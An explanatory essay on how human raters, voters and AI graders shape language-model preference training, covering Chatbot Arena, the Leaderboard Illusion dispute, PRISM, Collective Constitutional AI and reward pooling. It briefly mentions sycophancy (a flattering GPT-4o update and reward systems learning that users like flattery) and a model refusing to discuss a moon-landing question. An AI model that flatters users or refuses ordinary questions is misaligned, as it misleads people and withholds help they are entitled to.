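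Nobody seems to know much about who votes on Chatbot Arena. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that voters aren't paid and don't need to register. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's creators expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers. The operators now describe a mix of enthusiasts, students, developers and everyday users, but give no figures.

The French government's equivalent, *compar:IA* (2026), has a similar problem. Its volunteers tend to be people already interested in AI, and they may type short prompts to test the models instead of asking for help they need. People looking for a chatbot's mistakes are probably sharper critics than the average user, but they also care about different things.

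Voting is voluntary, so the site's operators also don't learn what visitors thought of most pairs. For the site's second anniversary, LMArena, as the operators then called themselves, reported more than 3 million votes and "tens of millions" of pairings shown to users. Even if that means only 20 million, visitors voted on about 15% of the pairs they saw. That is still far more than the share of answers that get a thumbs rating.

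The voters also became harder to please over time, without changing their minds about which model was better. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed during that time. In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024, when most of the votes came in.

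Chen and colleagues could partly test whether "both are bad" votes became more common because enthusiasts voted first and sceptics turned up later. The data include a scrambled identifier based on each voter's network address, though a whole household or university can share an address. Among 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. Later arrivals were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The rise remained when the researchers accounted for the language and difficulty of the prompts, though they couldn't read the prompts themselves.

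This is a good reason to prefer comparisons to ratings of single answers. If a company pools thumbs ratings from two years, the same answer could count as good in the first year and bad in the second, and the reward model would learn a difference that exists only in the raters. The company could correct for this by having people keep rating a few old, unchanged models. Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate the drift and reduced it from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

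### The Leaderboard Illusion

Companies care about their place in the ranking, so volunteers can influence a model even if the company never trains it on their votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. The operators, now called Arena, replied that the real effect is small, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. A model with an 11-point lead on Arena's scale wins about 51.6% of votes against the other model. Arena also said that a much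 larger figure in the critique, over 100 points, came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation between versions.

Arena is right that an advantage due to luck fades. But if the 27 versions really differ, the winner is the one these particular voters like best, and that advantage lasts. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. It is a benefit only if the voters' taste is a good guide to what other people need, and too little is known about the voters to tell. Users also favored OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update in a kind of vote.

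Singh and colleagues also objected that large companies get more of the data, and estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena disputed a claim that open models got only 8.8%, and put the figure at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with public weights but more restricted licences or data, a total of 38.6%.

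"The Leaderboard Illusion" offers weaker evidence that training on Arena data helps. In its experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain did not come from human votes. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do well on Arena-like prompts, which is worrying, but it does not show how far the model would climb the real ranking.

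Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. Arena said that any company could test privately if the site had capacity, and that the policy had been public since March 2024. It promised that if a company tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the new model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The critics' first demand was that Arena publish the scores of the rejected versions, which would show how hard a company had tried to please the voters. Arena didn't promise to do this. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had complained that Arena's initial replies skipped this point, and the longer reply doesn't really answer it either.

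### Whose judgment an AI grader applies

A company can avoid choosing raters by using an AI grader that applies written rules, but people's judgments still come in by other routes.

The most obvious influence comes from whoever writes the rules. Coyne points out that the principles in Constitutional AI are specific enough to carry some of the designers' preferences, whereas a rater told only to avoid harm has to decide what counts as harmful. Anthropic took some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a group of outsiders chosen to be representative writes the principles. Chalkidis thinks a later principle about respecting disability rights most likely came from this work. If so, these outsiders influenced the model without pressing a feedback button or rating an answer, and possibly without using it.

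The grader also has to interpret the rules. A principle may forbid insulting answers, but what the grader counts as an insult depends on the text it was trained on, so people who write a lot online influence it more than people who don't. Most graders have been through preference training too. If the raters who trained a grader liked confident answers, it may keep rewarding confidence long after those raters have left.

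AI grading reduces each rater's direct influence more than their total influence. If forty raters do equal work without AI, each supplies 2.5% of the comparisons. If an AI then adds nine comparisons for each human one, each rater's share falls to 0.25%. An engineer who rewrites one of the AI's principles can affect the 90% of comparisons that the AI makes, so a handful of people may have decided what the grader rewards.

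Chalkidis concludes from the Llama and Qwen reports that most alignment data are now generated by models, including both AI-written answers and AI judgments of answers. The documents don't show how much of the remaining human data is used to check the AI graders. That checking could give a small number of raters a lot of influence.

### Whose opinions models match

Comparing a model's opinions with people's is another way to find out whose judgments it has absorbed. Santurkar and colleagues developed the standard method in 2023. They turned Pew opinion surveys into a set of multiple-choice questions called OpinionQA and measured how closely a language model's answers matched those of different groups of Americans.

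Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied this method to seven open reward models, which is closer to the question of whose preferences the training rewards. Elle gave each reward model a survey question with each possible answer and converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population in which 40% chose one answer and 10% another. For questions with ordered answers, the match with a group is

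$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of possible answers and $W$ is the average number of steps along the scale that responses would have to move to turn one set of percentages into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

The reward models differed a lot in how well they matched people overall, but they mostly ranked the groups in a similar order. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and did worse with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. This is surprising if raters pass on their opinions, since about 90% of OpenAI's surveyed contractors had degrees. (None of the seven was OpenAI's own reward model, though.)

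Part of the pattern may come from the measure. Suppose a group's answers to a four-option question split 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | – |
| Model with no preference | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.87 |
| Model certain of the group's favourite | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.77 |

The indifferent model gets the better score, so a reward model that rates all the answers similarly will seem fairly close to any group whose opinions are spread out, and further from groups whose members mostly agree. This could explain why people with extreme views matched the reward models badly, even if the models hadn't absorbed anyone's opinions, and Elle's results don't rule it out.

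Studies of language models show a different pattern for education. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people with some college education best (93.7 out of 100) and people who hadn't finished high school worst (88.8). Scores varied much more between models than between groups. For Americans aged 65 and over, they ranged from 62.1 for OLMo 2, a small open model, to 92.1 for Claude.

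Gaps between countries may matter more. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that models match opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile better than in Myanmar or Egypt. Writing the questions in a local language brought the answers closer to local opinion in over 82% of the cases tested, which suggests that models have learned something about local opinion that their default answers don't reflect.

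None of these studies shows that raters caused the mismatch. It could also come from the text the model was trained on before any rater saw its answers, since that text doesn't represent everyone equally either. To separate the two possible causes, a company could train copies of one model on the judgments of different groups of raters and compare the results.

### Should raters resemble users?

The argument for choosing judges who resemble users is that people want different things from an answer, and a young graduate may guess wrongly what a retired farmer would find useful. Meta used a version of this argument to support learning directly from its users. Some researchers have responded by recruiting much broader panels, such as the 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026).

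Who the raters are doesn't always matter, though. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in everyday dilemmas, with ten raters for each dilemma. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders favoured actions showing a given trait about equally often. A company that had hired only one of these groups might therefore have got similar average results, although the groups could still have disagreed about particular dilemmas.

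A representative panel misses the same errors as the public. Suppose 5% of users can tell that a dose is wrong. A representative panel of 100 people will include about five who can, and the other 95 may well prefer the wrong answer because it is clearer. Adding more people of the same kind makes the result more precise but no more correct. A few pharmacists would judge the dose better, even if they were not representative of the users.

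The right choice of raters depends on the question, and Coyne's recommendations seem sensible to me on most points. He would pick raters for their knowledge when the question is whether a dose is accurate, and consult a cross-section of the community about whether something is offensive. He would give a representative group real authority over whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. He thinks companies may largely decide for themselves on tone, since it's their product. That is too generous, because a confident tone can make people trust a wrong answer, so a company that sets the tone to suit itself may also be deciding how often people check.

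Raters usually give a single overall verdict, which makes this advice hard to follow. Coyne would split the job into separate judgments, with different raters for each. A pharmacist could then check the dose while patients say whether they understood the explanation. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give clarity when it conflicts with accuracy.

Raters who are skilled, or who resemble the user, may still not know what the user meant. Ouyang and colleagues note that their contractors hadn't written the prompts and had to guess the intention behind them. If a prompt mentions Cambridge without saying which one, a rater with a doctorate in geography and the same age, income and education as the user still wouldn't know which the user had in mind.

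## Combining judgments from people who disagree

Even judges who resemble a company's users will disagree, but a standard reward model gives each answer a single score. If no one chooses a way to settle the disagreement, the training formula determines by default how their judgments are combined.

### Does it matter who judges?

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected judgments from 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited everyone through Prolific and paid £9 an hour. In the UK and the US, they matched the samples roughly to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas so that regions with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate.

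Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. The researchers then asked each participant for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. This produced 8,011 conversations. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike OpenAI's contractors, participants got no guidelines on what makes a good answer. Each rating is also linked to a profile of the person who gave it, which most preference data lacks.

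Background had some effect on what people talked about. The researchers tested links between identity and topic, and 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But people from a mix of backgrounds discussed most topics, and even those who asked the same question rated answers differently.

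The ranking of the models also depended on who was judging. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, since random samples of 100 people often differed on which of the top ten models was best. The subject mattered too, as the model Zephyr did well on controversial topics but poorly when people could talk about anything. Even a perfectly representative panel could therefore pick the wrong model for politics if it only discussed recipes.

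Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Larger representative groups mostly made better choices than smaller ones, and all-male groups tended to choose worse for everyone else. In the US data, though, groups of 100 white people chose models that were better on average for the whole population than those chosen by representative groups of 100, but worse for non-white people. A company that looked only at the average would not see that non-white people were worse off.

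No model suited a majority. Participants in the US sample chose the most popular model 45% of the time when it was one of four on offer. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone. They are probably right, but the 45% is weak evidence for it, because four equally good models would get 25% each even if everyone had the same taste. The studies also didn't train a model on the ratings, so they don't show how the ratings would have changed a chatbot.

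### Preferences that none of the answers express

People can only choose between the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One person might want a reply that draws on their faith, and another a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, the religious person will pick the best of them, and the data will record an ordinary preference. The company won't learn that this person wanted a religious reply, even though they gave feedback.

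To see how common this might be, the researchers, mostly at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers. One answer was balanced, two came from opposite ends of a scale of values, such as secular to traditional, or self-expression to economic and physical security, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. People in every country were spread widely around the middle of both scales. The English answers of 21 language models nearly all fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

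The 41% figure is rough. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, so it omits some of the evidence that people like what models already write. Each person's position also rests on about seven choices per scale, and even people choosing at random would differ somewhat. The evidence about the models is stronger. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average.

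Telling the models to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" helped a lot, with 60% of sets including a traditional answer. The researchers then tried to train two Llama models towards particular values, using questions from PRISM. Models trained on the varied answers beat the originals about 70–90% of the time, while those trained on independently written answers, even from 21 different models, did little better than the originals. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied answers, but not whether people would like the outcome.

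Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons aren't in English, and 2,215 of the annotators form samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where annotators disagree. That is impossible when only one person judges each comparison, as OpenAI usually had for InstructGPT. The training experiment didn't use these judgments, so it doesn't show how they would change a model.

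### Asking the public for rules

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used the website Polis to vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant.

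The researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 1}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 2})$$

Suppose group 1 contains 80% of the participants. A statement supported by all of group 1 and 40% of group 2 has 88% support overall but scores 0.40. A statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would become a rule.

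This scoring method protects a minority from rules it dislikes, but it can still exclude rules the minority needs. If everyone in the small group supports a statement but only half of the large group agrees, the statement scores 0.5 and is excluded.

About half of the ideas in the public's rules also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each set of rules and kept everything else the same, so this is the clearest case here of public input changing a model. The two models did equally well on tests of language and maths, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while Anthropic's model refused to answer. Raters preferred Anthropic's model for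 harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

The researchers could not directly measure whether either model followed its rules. Both models also learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, so the public's rules replaced only part of the usual process.

Participants mostly agreed, but it is easy to agree on broad statements. Nearly everyone can support a respectful chatbot and still disagree about whether a particular answer was respectful.

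OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI wrote three of the four answers to reflect different opinions, which partly avoids the problem that Zhang and colleagues found. It then had GPT-5 rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

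People agreed with GPT-5's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the document, so the 80% doesn't measure only support for the written rules.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. Participants never saw the final proposals. In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence but had no authority. In the October version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) allows persuasive political writing for a broad audience but not for targeted groups. It still rules out most erotica, though it notes that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode".

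OpenAI has some good reasons to keep the final say. For instance, someone judging a single answer can't see the risk of large-scale political manipulation. The survey led to changes in a document, but the announcement doesn't compare a model's behaviour before and after those changes.

The same participants also rated and wrote criteria for a good answer to each prompt. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released these criteria in two versions. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of them contradictory. The shorter version keeps up to four that are popular and compatible, and the researchers say it often reflects the biases of the dominant views.

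One prompt is a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion says the chatbot should include relevant Islamic context, and another says it should avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it. The short version omits both. It includes a criterion for a neutral tone, which both sides might accept, but anyone training on the short version wouldn't know there had been a disagreement.

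When 982 people ranked new answers, both versions matched the crowd's average ranking about equally well, on 75–76% of pairs. This suggests that the short version loses little information about the average person, but a test against the average can hardly detect whether it loses much about the minority. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score existing models and didn't train a new one.

### What pooling does to disagreement

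Most preference data goes into a reward model without anyone sorting out the disagreements first. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% prefer B. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward gap of

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

If the minority is half as likely to rate, the ratings split 80 to 10 and the gap rises to ln 8, or about 2.08. The reward model then predicts that 89% of people prefer A.

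The gap would also be 1.39 if everyone mildly preferred A and picked it four times out of five. The reward model learns the same gap from this shared preference as from a firm split between two groups, although giving everyone A is much more reasonable when the preference is shared.

The next stage of training can make the split more extreme. Developers usually penalise a language model for drifting from its starting point. If the strength of this penalty is β and the model initially writes A and B equally often, training pushes it towards the ratio

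$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

With β at 1, the model writes A four times as often as B. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that ratio to about a million, so the 20% who prefer B almost never get it.

With more than two answers, the result depends on which ones are in the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when something the reward model doesn't see, such as the rater's identity, affects the choices. They proved that the reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. (The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often, so real reward models will only follow the rule approximately.)

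Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B. That may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But if C weren't in the data, A would win, even though nobody's opinion of A or B had changed. The majority could also make A win by falsely claiming to rank the answers A, C, B, which would lower B's average to 40% and leave A ahead with 60%. Ordinary raters are unlikely to work this out, but an organised group could.

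Pooling also does not account for how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions chatbot asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for college. Suppose the information mildly annoys 80% of users, a loss of 1 point each, and benefits the rest by 20 points each. Including it would benefit users by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points on average, but they vote 80 to 20 against it, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

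Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from comparisons alone. Standard training gets that ranking right if people's opinions vary in the same way for every answer. It gets the ranking wrong when an answer matters a lot to a few people and very little to everyone else.

### Asking how strongly people feel

A company could ask raters to score how good or harmful an answer is. But people use scales differently, so a 4 from one person may mean the same as a 2 from another.

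*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures to distinguish between how raters from different groups use a severity scale and how well they tell mild violations from serious ones. One checks whether an answer is more likely to be unsafe each time the rater's score goes up. The other is roughly the chance that a rater scores a random unsafe answer higher than a random safe one.

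Suppose one rater gives only scores of 0 or 4, and another gives only 1 or 2. Both give their higher score to 80% of unsafe answers and 10% of safe ones. Both raters get 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on the second measure. But their average scores for unsafe answers are 3.2 and 1.8, so if a company averaged everyone's ratings, the first rater would influence the result far more.

The measures need a standard for what is unsafe, and Mishra and colleagues use the verdicts of either trained raters or the rest of the crowd. If a group recognises an insult that everyone else misses, its members will therefore look like poor raters. The researchers suggest using the measures to select responsive raters from each group, but that could exclude the people with the most to add, as screening for agreement can.

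### Ways to preserve disagreement, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to weight groups. If a company knows that B's supporters rate half as often, it can count each of their ratings twice, which is inverse propensity weighting again. The gap then returns to 1.39, and A still wins. If the company gave both groups equal weight, A and B would tie, but a fifth of users would then have as much influence as the other four-fifths. The company can't use statistics to decide which weighting is fairer.

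Weighting also works badly for small groups. A representative panel of 1,000 people includes about ten from a group that makes up 1% of the population. If seven of them prefer B, the true share in the group could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Giving those ten more weight won't make the estimate more precise.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range if people disagree about it. They tested this on data that combined judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. When a prompt tried to trick a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One version of their method, which scored each answer by the bottom of its range, did so 13% of the time. This version picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts 66% of the time, compared with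 68% for the standard model.

That is a good tradeoff for safety, but the disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions. Among people with different values, judging answers by the bottom of the range could give a small group a veto and favour bland answers that nobody hates. The method also learns only from comparisons, so it still can't reliably measure how much each side cares.

Another option is to train several reward models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, describes some methods that train one for each segment of the population, and others that build a small set whose combined choices reproduce the overall split. With the second kind, if 80% of users preferred answer A and 20% preferred B, a company could give A to 80% of users and B to the rest. If it didn't know who preferred which, only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of users would get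 the answer they wanted, compared with 80% if everyone got A. The minority would still benefit, because 20% of them would get B instead of none.

To give B to the right people, the company has to learn about individuals. Few users provide enough data for a reward model of their own, so the methods in the review often combine shared ones:

$$r_{\text{user}} = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ might reward brevity and $r_2$ warmth, and the company estimates each user's weights from a handful of choices. This suits matters of taste, and it would stop people who like brief answers from imposing them on everyone else. But the company can't estimate weights for a user who never reacts, so that user would presumably get the average ones. The people who already give feedback could therefore benefit most from personalisation. The system could also learn that a particular user likes flattery,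 which is close to the targeting that Williams and colleagues found in their simulations.

Group-level rewards need less data from each person, but the company has to know or guess which group someone belongs to. A religious person may want a secular answer, and a guess based on nationality or age would often be wrong. The chatbot could just ask the grieving user which kind of answer they want.

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) suggest that chatbots should acknowledge the limits of their perspective, point out conflicts between values, and change position for good reasons, not because a user insists. Users whose views were outvoted would then at least learn that reasonable people disagree. The researchers recognise that someone still has to decide what counts as a good reason. People who want a quick answer may also find the caveats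 annoying, and if they rate such answers badly, training on their ratings will remove the caveats.

Companies could also let people discuss a question before they decide. Polis does this only partly, since participants vote on each other's statements but don't debate them. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants didn't weigh trade-offs, such as the one between allowing erotica and protecting children, and says people need more time and context to do so. Discussion takes longer and reaches fewer people, and confident speakers can dominate it. It is better suited to setting a few general rules than to judging millions of answers.

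*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the demand for consistent, usable products tends to smooth over disagreement unless companies commit to preserving it. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in collective alignment, and it suggested in its 2025 announcement that future work could define several defaults for people with different values.

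### Errors that a representative panel can't see

In the earlier drug-dose example, only 5% of a representative panel can tell that the dose is wrong. If all of them prefer the correct answer but 60% of the other members prefer the wrong one, the correct answer gets 5% + 38% = 43% of the votes and loses. It would win only if more than one in six members could spot the mistake.

The remedies above wouldn't help much. Demographic weights don't identify the people who know about drugs, and in a reward model that predicts a range of scores, a 57–43 split would look like a difference in taste. Personalisation would give the wrong dose to everyone who liked how the answer was written.

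Discussion could help, because one pharmacist can explain the mistake to everyone else. But a randomly chosen panel of twelve has only a 46% chance of including one of the 5% who would notice it. Organisers would have to invite an expert, and then the panel's verdict would depend partly on whom they invited.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) supports representing different values but argues that developers should first set an objective minimum standard that no vote can override. It accepts that this would rule out many preferences people actually have. The proposal is easy to defend for a drug dose, which experts can check. It is much harder to apply to political persuasion or religious advice, where people disagree about what the minimum standard should be, and a developer could present its own values as objective.
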